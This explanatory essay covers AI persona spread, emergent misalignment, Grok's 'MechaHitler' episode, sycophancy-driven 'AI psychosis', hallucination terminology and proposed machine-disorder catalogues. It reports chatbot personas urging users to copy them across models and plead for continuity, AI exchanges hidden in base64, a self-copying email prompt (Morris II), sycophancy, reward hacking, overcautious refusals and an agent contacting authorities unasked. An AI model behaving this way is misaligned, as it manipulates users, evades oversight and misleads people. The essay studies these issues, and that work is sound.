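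Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's internal activity. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, described it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They find the pattern of activity that corresponds to an unwanted trait and add it during fine-tuning. Because the pattern is already present, training does less to build it into the weights. They stop adding it when training ends. They reported that this limited unwanted traits in two small open models with little loss of general ability. Anthropic compared the method to a vaccine.

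Inoculation prompting and preventative steering resemble vaccination in one way, because they deliberately introduce a controlled dose of something harmful. But a vaccine prompts the body to develop lasting defences before an infection, whereas these methods act during the exposure and the model develops no defence. Steering works more like a splint, which carries a load so that the limb doesn't have to.

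A vaccine gives a person some protection against future exposure to the virus, but nothing in either mechanism would protect a model if somebody later fine-tuned it on bad data without the extra instruction or the artificial pattern. Unlike a vaccine, training with the extra instruction can also leave behind a phrase that triggers the bad behaviour.

### What a model organism can show

Biologists study model organisms such as mice and fruit flies because they are convenient to study and similar enough to other species for some findings to carry over. AI researchers have borrowed the term for models they deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Wang and colleagues describe such work by Turner and colleagues, who studied emergent misalignment in small models, some with only half a billion weights. Models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time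 while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

The closest biological counterpart to a deliberately misaligned model is a mouse engineered to develop tumours. Researchers can use the mouse to test whether a drug shrinks a tumour, but not to estimate how many people will get cancer. Similarly, they can use the model to show that a fault is possible, trace its cause and test a remedy. The 40% rate reflects how hard Turner and colleagues tried to produce the fault, so it doesn't indicate how often misalignment occurs in products.

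Applying a finding from one model to another is also harder to justify than applying it from one species to another. Mice and humans inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor, so there is reason to expect similar mechanisms. Two companies' models may have similar designs and training texts but no common ancestor. Vetter and colleagues found similar persona patterns in four models, which is some evidence that the mechanism is shared. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had no consistent effect in models below 200 billion weights, so a small model trained on that code would have been a poor stand-in for GPT-4o.

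## Can a chatbot persona be a parasite?

In spring 2025, some ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened" as a named character, often one preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Adele Lopez called these characters spiral personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). People can carry a persona from one AI model to another by copying text between chats. Lopez counts a persona as a parasite only if it harms its user, but she thinks most spiral personas do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

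### Seeds, spores and manifestos

In the typical case Lopez describes, the awakening happened in early or mid-April, when the user's Reddit account showed at most a new interest in ChatGPT or AI. In May the user introduced the chatbot on Reddit with its long manifesto about its own existence, and the pair called themselves a "dyad". The user's earlier interests faded from the account. By July some users did little except copy messages between their own chatbot and someone else's. One of these exchanges switched to base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, so the users probably couldn't read what they were passing on.

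Many pairs also tried to produce more personas. They posted "seeds", short prompts meant to awaken a similar character in other people's chats. They also made "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that a user can restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. The chatbot itself often suggested this transfer. Some pairs wrote manifestos with the explicit aim of getting them into the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the right sort of character.

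Lopez gathered her cases by reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, and found few full transcripts. A persona that never urged its user to post would rarely turn up in this search, so the collection can't show how often personas push to spread. It also gives no base rate. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, as Lopez assumes, 1,000 cases would be about one in 190,000. She lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether these were unusually common.

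Much of the pattern also points to a common cause. Nearly all the cases began with one model, GPT-4o. They multiplied soon after OpenAI updated it on 27 March and declined after OpenAI retired it on 7 August, although the company brought it back within days. Some users were upset to find that strangers had posted "their" insights, which Lopez takes as evidence that the themes arose independently in most chats. But in the few transcripts she found, the users had often started with a seed. To estimate how much of the growth came from transmission, we would need to know what share of all users had seen a seed before the awakening.

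### What is the parasite?

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. Selection acts on replicators, which are things that exist in many copies and leave more copies if they have the right features. Douglas argues that the replicator here is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, rather than the model or the persona. The pattern's hosts are the model that writes the text and the user who posts it, while the persona is more like a symptom.

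On this view, a pleasant persona can belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. Suppose a gentle persona tells users that it dreads the end of the chat, and 30 in 100 of them then post a seed that awakens four more personas on average. Each persona leads to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 new ones, so the pattern grows. If a hostile persona moves only 5 in 100 users to post such a seed, each persona leads to 0.2 new ones and the pattern dies out. The gentle persona need not be deceptive. Douglas adds that selection might favour personas that appear to suffer, or really do, since distress gets people to act.

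In parasitology, virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host. Taking more from a host can help a parasite reproduce, but a parasite that kills its host too early can't spread. The most advantageous level of virulence therefore depends on how the parasite gets from one host to another.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm that selection would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back | Low |
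| Posts on Reddit or Discord | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Text aimed at training data | To upload it once | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit, though harm needn't follow |

Douglas draws four predictions from this:

1. Within about a year, distinct strains will specialise in different routes and different kinds of user.
2. Features that help a pattern spread, such as pleas for continuity and campaigns for AI rights, will last longer than decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols.
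3. If companies suppress the personas, subtler versions will appear within months.
4. Cases will divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between.

The prediction about strains is the easiest to test. Douglas says it fails if the personas still look alike in late 2026, or if single personas commonly use several routes. Douglas also allows that differences may take longer to show if few people are affected. Lopez's cases already seem to count against the prediction, because the same pairs often combined seeds, manifestos and a private relationship. A proper test would need a new sample, collected the same way as hers and sorted by people who don't know which route each persona used.

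The others are harder to assess. Features could last without selection if models tend to write about consciousness anyway, as they did in the experiments where Papadopoulos and colleagues found a "viral persona". Users can deliberately reword posts that moderators have deleted, which would look like evolution from outside. Public reports would seem to show a split between mild and harmful cases whether or not one existed, because the worst cases reach the newspapers and the middling ones don't.

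### Objections, prions and training data

A reader of Lopez's post objected that it left out the users' reasons. The reader argued that if people believe a sentient being is in trouble, posting on its behalf is misguided altruism, which requires no parasite. The reader compared her approach to describing Christianity as a text that makes its hosts build large halls and read aloud in them, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host's willingness doesn't matter, since an ant infected with the cordyceps fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling.

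She is right that a willing host can still have a parasite. But the reader's objection matters for predicting which texts will spread, because that depends on what people find convincing. A theory that treats users only as carriers can't explain why they passed on spiral texts but ignored most of what chatbots wrote.

Commenters on *Persona Parasitology* questioned whether selection among patterns was needed as an explanation. One argued that a model trained to win users' approval learns that vague spiritual talk pleases some of them and steers conversations towards it. The commenter's best evidence was that new cases seemed to stop forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone, since a pattern that moved easily between models shouldn't have depended so heavily on one. Another commenter pointed out that an AI system can improve a message by reasoning about its audience, whereas biological parasites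 depend on chance mutations. Douglas answered that human cultures also evolve partly by selection even though people plan, but was very unsure how far this applies to AI.

Douglas suggests that prions may be a better comparison than viruses. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way. It can arise spontaneously, and it spreads by reshaping material the host already has. The comparison fits the evidence well, because many models can apparently produce a spiral persona and a seed only has to bring it out. But it also weakens the predictions about strains, because a pattern that keeps arising spontaneously needn't descend from an earlier one that spread successfully.

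Another commenter doubted that training data played any part, since everything Lopez described happened inside chats. The dates support this doubt for the first wave. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Lopez found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025, so there were hardly any spiral posts for the model to learn from.

A persona could reach later models through their training data. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) studied Sydney, a persona that appeared by accident in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Microsoft changed Bing within weeks, but Sydney's conversations had already spread through blogs and newspapers and, they say, into the training data of newer models. The researchers asked 12 models to write fables, in some cases with only "You are Sydney" as the system prompt. With that prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet repeated nearly identical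 phrases, as the original Sydney often did. The original's repetition probably came from a technical fault that newer models don't have.

This suggests that a persona can persist in training data, but the researchers had to prompt for it by name, so the result doesn't show that a model would adopt the persona unprompted. Testing that would require comparing two models trained identically, except that only one had the spiral manifestos in its training data.

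### Did Grok catch "MechaHitler"?

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats this as a character trait spreading through the internet while the model was in use. On that reading, some sessions of Grok used the name in posts, and other sessions adopted it after reading those posts or users' jokes about them.

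xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update late on 7 July restored some old instructions for 16 hours. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, this led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. The instructions were a common cause, but they also made Grok more susceptible to what it read.

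Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls two precedents with different apparent causes. In May 2025 Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt. In 2016 Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release. Musk suggested another cause in a 12 July post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", which would put part of the fault in the weights.

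The best evidence of transmission comes from a few days later. Willison quotes an xAI statement of 15 July saying that when users asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. One model's behaviour had therefore affected another's through public posts. xAI then added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. There is no evidence on whether Grok 4's answers went on to influence further sessions.

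xAI could check what was in Grok's context for each reply on 8 July. If Grok used the name "MechaHitler" just as often when it wasn't already in the context, the shared instructions would be enough to explain the outburst. If the name was rare until a few posts went viral, and then appeared mainly in replies with those posts in context, it spread. A better test would be to rerun the saved threads with and without the old instructions, and with and without the earlier "MechaHitler" posts. xAI says it experimented with the instructions to find the harmful lines, but its statement includes no rates.

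Outsiders can't easily supply the missing evidence. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic filter flagged only 0.09% of Grok's replies as toxic. These mostly followed requests to play a character or copied a user's hostile tone, which makes xAI's account of the threads more plausible. But the filter flagged no attacks on people's identity, even though the period includes the antisemitic posts. The researchers warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them, and they also sampled fewer conversations in July.

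### "AI psychosis" is a condition of users

Clinicians use "AI psychosis" to describe people whose delusions seem to develop or worsen through long conversations with a chatbot, not a disorder of machines. Psychosis involves delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech, often with a serious decline in everyday functioning. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) recounts the case of a 47-year-old man who became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after a chatbot repeatedly endorsed his ideas. Lopez regards psychosis as the exception among users with spiral personas. She thinks the two often occur together because they share a cause, the April 2025 update that let ChatGPT remember past chats.

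Hudon and Stip use the term only as a descriptive label. They don't propose a new diagnosis or claim that chatbots cause psychosis, and they say nobody knows how common such cases are. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes the evidence as early commentaries, concerns informed by media reports and emerging survey data. The direction of causation is also uncertain. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, it is equally plausible that already vulnerable people use chatbots intensively, which then makes their condition worse.

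Clinicians do have an account of how that could happen. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, reported cases often begin with practical questions and move on to personal ones, where the chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, known as sycophancy, strengthens their beliefs. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen those beliefs. The paper compares this to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

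Suppose each extra point of suspicion in the user's messages adds 0.8 points to the chatbot's replies, and each point there adds 0.5 to the user's next message. An initial rise of 10 points in the user's suspicion leads to a further rise of 4, then 1.6, and the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17. If the product of the two effects were greater than 1, the suspicion would keep growing. The arithmetic is the same as for a reproduction number, but this loop involves only one user and one chatbot. It gives no reason to expect the delusion to spread to other users, and it doesn't require the chatbot to have been infected beforehand.

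Dohnány and colleagues looked for such a loop in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This supports the part of the theory about chatbots, but a language model playing a patient is weak evidence about real patients. The researchers call much of their proposal speculative. They suggest a public system for reporting new cases, modelled on Britain's scheme for drug side effects. It would help identify patterns, but reports alone wouldn't show how common the problem is.

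A sycophantic chatbot may mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a user gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the theory is true than if it is false. Five separate agreements raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, or a 78% chance. The reasoning is sound, but a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed anyway, so its agreement was not evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies a formal model of this problem. Restricting the simulated chatbot to factual statements didn't remove the effect, since a chatbot can mislead by choosing which facts to mention. Telling the simulated users about sycophancy didn't remove it either.

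## Do AI systems hallucinate, and can they be mentally ill?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt, which most people call hallucination. The word comes from psychiatry, but engineers use it for a faulty output, not an illness. Some researchers have proposed catalogues of machine disorders, modelled on psychiatric manuals. "AI psychosis", by contrast, is a condition of users. Researchers have put very few of the proposed machine disorders through the tests that psychiatrists apply to human diagnoses, and none has passed so far.

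### From invented pixels to false statements

In computer vision, hallucination was at first something engineers wanted. In *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade described a program that sharpened small, blurred pictures of faces, such as those from surveillance cameras. The program filled in the missing detail from what it had learned about other faces. It raised the resolution four to eight times, and Baker and Kanade described the extra pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". The result could be convincing and still be wrong about the person.

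By the late 2010s, machine translation researchers were using "hallucination" to mean a fault. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) follows an earlier review in tracing the AI sense of the word to image generators that produced distorted or invented objects. In both the useful and the faulty sense, a system adds detail that its input doesn't contain, but in the faulty sense nobody wanted that detail.

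The technical meaning is also broader than the everyday one, in which a hallucination is a false statement. Šekrst quotes a definition that counts a response as a hallucination if it can't be fully verified from its source material. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, such as a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source doesn't mention, so even an accurate sentence in a summary can count as one.

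### What is wrong with the word?

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice that seems to come from outside when the room is empty. A language model that invents a court case has no such experience. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo made this objection to the term in *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations* (2023).

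Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, defends the comparison with human hallucination. Barros adopts a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and corrects the prediction against the evidence. When the evidence is weak, a person can perceive what the brain predicted instead of what is there. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, for example, people who are losing their sight see images generated by their visual system. A language model also predicts, and when it has learned little about a question it still produces a plausible continuation.

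The structural similarity is real, but it covers correct guesses as well as false ones. People and models also correct mistakes differently. A person who sees a figure in a dark room can turn on the light, but a model working only from text has nothing to check its guess against unless a developer gives it a search tool. Barros's argument is theoretical and includes no experiments.

Østergaard and Nielbo also argued that the word "hallucination" stigmatises people with psychosis by associating one of their symptoms with unreliable machines. This is plausible, but their article was a short commentary that didn't measure readers' attitudes.

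A third complaint is that the word covers failures with different causes. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) imagines two models that both hallucinate. One learned false facts from its training data, while the other has instructions that press it to answer no matter how unsure it is. Correcting the data would help the first model, and rewriting the instructions would help the second. In human psychiatry, too, one symptom can have different causes. According to *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), a conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatments.

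This is a good reason not to treat "hallucination" as a diagnosis, but the word can still be useful, as "fever" is to doctors even though fevers have hundreds of causes.

### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on generative AI, which defines it as confidently stated but false content. In medicine, people confabulate when they fill gaps in a damaged memory with invented events, without meaning to deceive. This is closer than hallucination to what a language model does, because it involves no false perception. But confabulation is also a symptom, so changing the term does little to address the worry about stigma. The term also implies a memory that used to work, while a model asked for an obscure person's birthday may never have learned it.

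In 2023 the psychiatrist Robin Emsley argued for the non-medical term "fabrication", after ChatGPT had given him false references. But people who fabricate something usually know that they are making it up, and whether a language model knows or intends anything is disputed. Freire and colleagues warn that even experts assume an answer to this question when they use intentional language.

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" as an alternative to "hallucination" in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who have to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. They separate hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which doesn't, and argue that ChatGPT produces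 at least the soft kind.

A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, which explains why both are worded with equal confidence. This also makes "bullshit" a poor name for the fault, because the word would apply to the true sentences too. Telling a lawyer that all ten of her citations are bullshit doesn't help her find out which ones are invented.

### Marks for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues explain many false answers as guesses. In one example, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

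A model trained on text can learn spelling from many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn them one by one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after this training.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who pick the models with the highest scores therefore favour models that are good at guessing.

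Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better reply. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

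On this account hallucination isn't inevitable, whereas Barros thinks any system that can make inferences must sometimes hallucinate. A program that answers only from a database, and otherwise returns "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be much less useful, so Barros may still be right that there is a trade-off.

The guessing account is a fair test of the rival words.

| Word | What fits | What doesn't fit |
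|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The answer has no evidence behind it | A false perception |
| Confabulation | A plausible answer fills a gap | Damage to a memory that once worked |
| Fabrication | The answer is made up | An intention to deceive |
| Bullshit | A wrong answer costs no more than an honest "I don't know" | Indifference to truth, since only a correct answer earns the point |

"Guess" fits better than any of these, and it suggests a remedy, which is to change how answers are marked. But it doesn't cover a model that repeats a common falsehood from its training data, because that model has learned the wrong answer. The argument is mainly mathematical, and it doesn't establish how many of the errors people meet in practice are guesses.

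### Thirty-two machine disorders

Watson and Hessami (2025), in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, list hallucination as one of 32 AI dysfunctions, under the Latin name *Confabulatio Simulata*. They diagnose a chatbot that refuses harmless requests with Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome, and one that puts a user's feelings before accuracy with Parasitic Hyperempathy. They stress that the psychiatric terms are an analogy and that they aren't claiming machines are conscious or suffer.

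"Psychopathia Machinalis" defines a synthetic pathology as a persistent, maladaptive departure from normal or intended operation that seriously impairs the system's function, reliability or alignment. Isolated errors and simple bugs do not qualify.

To build the list, they started with failures that AI researchers had already named, such as hallucination and reward hacking. They then collected public reports of strange behaviour from laboratories, blogs and journalists, and looked for recurring patterns. Using human psychopathology as a template, they sorted the patterns into seven groups, from failures of knowledge to failures of values. Finally, they checked that each disorder had a plausible cause specific to AI and didn't duplicate another.

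The examples suggest that the last step didn't go far enough. Sydney, the Bing chatbot's persona, illustrates eight of the 32 disorders, and a single *New York Times* article is the source for three of those eight examples. The list may contain several names for one pattern, although Sydney may also have had many things wrong with it.

Some entries also do not fit the definition. In Cross-Session Context Shunting, one user's data appear in another user's session, and the framework's table lists the cause as an "implementation bug". In the most extreme disorder, Übermenschal Ascendancy, an AI system invents new values and discards human constraints as obsolete. The example is an agent that, while doing tax research, tried to report its findings to the tax authorities through an outdated interface.

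### A diagnosis of contagion

One of the 32 is Contagious Misalignment Syndrome, or *Contraimpressio Infectiva*. Watson and Hessami's example is Morris II, the self-copying email prompt. The table below shows the entry alongside that example.

| Field | The entry | Morris II |
|---|---|---|
| Main symptom | Rapid, contagion-like spread of misalignment among connected AI systems | A prompt spread between assistants, stole data and sent spam |
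| Autonomy of the systems affected | High | Modest: the assistants read and answered email |
| Causes | Viral prompts; compromised updates | A viral prompt |
| Outlook if untreated | Critical | Unknown, as it was a laboratory test |

When a malicious email spreads through a network of AI assistants, it is hard to say whether the patient is a single assistant or the whole network. An assistant that would obey such an email has a security flaw whether or not one ever arrives. But the main symptom is the spread between assistants, which a doctor couldn't observe by examining one of them alone.

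A bigger problem is that the same diagnosis can have two different causes. A viral prompt passes from one system to another, whereas a compromised update from one developer affects each system directly, and the remedy is to withdraw the update. An examiner who made this diagnosis would still not know whether anything had spread between systems.

The entry also gives no threshold for spread. An attack that reaches two assistants and dies out, with a reproduction number below 1, could receive the same diagnosis as one that reaches thousands. The disorder is one of only two, out of 32, with the highest risk rating, but Watson and Hessami describe the ratings as presumed.

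### Case reports for machines

Jeong's *Model Medicine* is broader, and Jeong describes it as mostly a plan. It divides the field into 15 subdisciplines, including anatomy, genetics, diagnostics and therapeutics, and sorts existing research into them, classing work on a model's internal circuits as anatomy and benchmarks as diagnostic tests. One component, a set of imaging tools called Neural MRI, already works. Jeong says that a proposed index of model temperament lacks validation beyond a few initial cases and that the treatment framework is "entirely theoretical".

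*M-CARE*, the more concrete follow-up, presents 20 case reports in a standard format that runs from the presenting concern, through alternative diagnoses, to a follow-up plan. Eight cases come from agents in use, eight from laboratory experiments and four from published work. Jeong grades the evidence for each case on a four-level scale, and most fall in the lowest two levels. One case rests on a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them.

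In the experimental case, called Shell-Induced Behavioral Override, models that cooperated by default stopped cooperating when their instructions told them to behave differently. Jeong uses "shell" to mean a model's instructions and surroundings, as opposed to its weights. An index of how strongly the instructions changed behaviour was 0.75 in a trust game and 0.10 in chess.

This measurement is useful, and it supports Jeong's advice to look at the instructions before retraining a model. It is less clear why the measured behaviour is a disorder, since companies pay for models that follow instructions and a model that ignored them would be more worrying.

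### Can a model get stuck in depression?

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* looks for illness inside the model instead of cataloguing behaviour. The study uses a network theory in which symptoms can cause one another. For example, guilt may cause a depressed mood, which causes hopelessness, which causes more guilt. The researchers therefore looked for symptoms that spread to other symptoms, persisted after the original trigger had gone, and resisted correction.

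The researchers studied twelve open-weight models for six symptoms of depression, such as low self-esteem, and six opposite symptoms of mania, such as grandiosity. For each symptom, they trained a detector to find a matching pattern in the model's internal activity. They could measure that pattern and artificially strengthen it.

In the main experiment, a model answered the same 30 questions about its symptoms in each of 50 rounds. For each question, it saw only its previous answers to the other 29, so it couldn't copy its last answer to that question. The researchers strengthened one symptom for the first 25 rounds and then stopped.

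Artificially strengthening one symptom of depression activated others, and the same happened with mania, but depressive and manic symptoms had much less effect on each other. Many symptoms persisted through the 25 rounds after the strengthening stopped. Both effects were stronger in larger models.

The symptoms also changed behaviour. In simulated encounters with another model, strengthening a negative bias made the main model less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive and avoidant. The researchers tested resistance to correction by telling models to respond normally and neutrally. The instruction worked better when one symptom was active than when several were. Larger models followed it better overall, but having several symptoms also added more resistance in larger models.

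These results fit the network theory, but the persistence has a simpler explanation. When the push ends, the model's input still contains 29 gloomy answers, and it writes a thirtieth to match. The loop depends partly on this text, so deleting the old answers might end it at once. The researchers reply that a model matching its earlier text should resist correction more when only one symptom is active, since the text is then more uniform. They found that pattern mainly in models with fewer than 4 billion weights.

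A persona could explain both findings. Guilt, hopelessness and low self-esteem together suggest a depressed person, whom a model can imitate at length, while guilt alone suggests no particular character. The researchers consider personas too vague to test, but OpenAI's experiments with the "toxic persona" show that at least some claims about personas are testable.

In any case, the researchers say that their findings aren't evidence that models suffer or have mental disorders in a clinical sense.

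### What counts as a disorder?

Philosophers disagree about whether mental disorder is a well-defined category, even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* describes a worry that common-sense ideas of mental disorder may not match anything science can study, and the practical reply that clinicians and researchers need a common framework.

In one influential account, Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction occurs when some part of a person fails to do what evolution selected it to do. The heart was selected to pump blood, so a heart that can't pump is dysfunctional. The failure must also harm the person, and what counts as harm depends partly on a society's values. On this view, grief is painful but isn't a disorder if the mechanisms behind it are working as they should.

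Evolution didn't produce language models, so applying the definition to them requires a substitute for natural function. Training is the closest parallel to natural selection, because it keeps whatever earns reward. The developer's intention is a more obvious choice, because people decide what an object such as a toaster is for by what its maker intended.

| Case | Function as what training selected | Function as what the developer intended |
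|---|---|---|
| A model guesses instead of admitting ignorance | Working, if guesses earned points | Failing |
| A model cheats on a faulty test | Working, if cheating earned reward | Failing |
| A model stops cooperating when its instructions tell it to compete | Working | Working |
| ChatGPT produces gibberish after a software bug | Failing | Failing |

Whether reward hacking is healthy or dysfunctional therefore depends on whose function counts. The human taste for sugar is similar, since it does what evolution selected it to do but is bad for people surrounded by cheap sweets. On Wakefield's account, the problem would lie in the surroundings, which for reward hacking include the faulty test. This view is helpful because it directs attention to the people who wrote the test.

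Judging a system by its developer's intention gives the more natural verdict, but it makes "disorder" mean little more than "defect". It also lets developers decide what is healthy. If a company wants its chatbot to flatter people so that they keep talking, a chatbot that does so has no disorder by this standard. Watson and Hessami partly avoid this problem by including ethical constraints in their definition of normal operation, but someone still has to choose those constraints.

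The requirement of harm is also hard to apply to AI systems. Depression harms the person who has it, but when an agent cheats on a test, the cheating harms the customer who receives the broken program. Nobody knows whether the agent itself can be harmed.

### Do examiners agree?

Psychiatrists can test a diagnosis in practice without settling what a disorder is. They can check whether different examiners reach the same diagnosis, whether the condition follows a similar course in the people who receive it, and whether the diagnosis predicts which treatment will work.

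Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Clinicians agree on some psychiatric diagnoses much more than on others. Before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association had pairs of clinicians examine the same patients. Kappa measures their agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that six diagnoses scored between 0.20 and 0.39, and three scored below 0.20. The highest score was 0.78, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

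Watson and Hessami ran a small test of their own framework. Twelve colleagues read 20 short descriptions of incidents and picked one of three disorders for each. On average, they chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Two self-described experts had a kappa of 0.70, which means they agreed on about 16 of the 20 incidents if chance agreement was one in three.

That result looks better than those for much of the DSM-5, but the test was far easier. Clinicians had to interview a patient and choose from a whole manual, while these raters chose from three options and couldn't answer that none applied. The 83.8% is also less impressive than it sounds, because each rater helps determine the most popular answer. Twelve people choosing at random among three options would average about 48% on the same measure.

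Some descriptions revealed the answer. One quoted researchers' conclusion that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the options was "Lies about its own reasoning process". Another described a human engineer who founded a church to worship AI, and its three possible diagnoses were all disorders of AI systems.

Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In *Not Self-Decidable*, four language models judged which written rules an automatic checker could enforce. They agreed fairly often on rules for AI agents, partly because they made the same overconfident claims. When all four judged a rule enforceable, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% where the answer was clear. A developer who used several models to diagnose another could have the same problem.

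Even perfect agreement about who fits a label doesn't show that the label predicts anything. Astrologers agree on who is a Gemini, but being a Gemini predicts nothing about a person. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) discusses a more serious example. Examiners diagnose psychopathy with a standard checklist, but Cooperman quotes the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen as saying that people with the diagnosis do as well as anyone else in empathy experiments. Many psychologists still defend the diagnosis. Cooperman also compares emergent misalignment to psychopathy, while admitting to "forcing the analogy". If Larsen is right, the comparison would bring predictions into AI research that have already failed in people.

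### Does the condition last, and what relieves it?

In 1958 a doctor named Connell described 42 patients who had taken amphetamine and developed a psychosis that looked just like paranoid schizophrenia. Later experiments produced the same psychosis in volunteers, and it cleared up within days of the last dose. Psychiatric manuals now distinguish a drug-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether the symptoms outlast the drug.

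*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes an equivalent test for AI, to show whether a state is in the context or the weights. The test is to open a new conversation with nothing carried over, and if the state remains, it is in the weights.

In the best-known case of an anxious AI, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire, and it scored in the range for little or no anxiety. After reading a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush, it scored in the high range. The model's weights hadn't changed, so it would have scored low again in a new conversation.

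A relaxation text also brought the score part of the way down, which looks like a response to treatment. Such a response can be good evidence that two conditions are alike. The psychiatrist Solomon Snyder argued that amphetamine psychosis was a useful model of schizophrenia because the same drugs relieved both. But GPT-4 had learned from a lot of writing about how people feel after trauma and after relaxation, so it could have produced the rise and the fall by imitating that writing, without anything that worked like anxiety.

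An experiment on people suggests how researchers might separate these explanations. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received shocks after seeing it, another watched somebody else receive them, and the third was only told that shocks would follow. All three reacted alike when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be consciously seen, the group that had only been told about the shocks stopped reacting. The similar reactions to the visible face had therefore depended on different processes.

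Nobody has yet found such a test for AI. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. Most compared the affected machine with an identical copy, which is good evidence that something had changed. But none ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, without a conclusive result.

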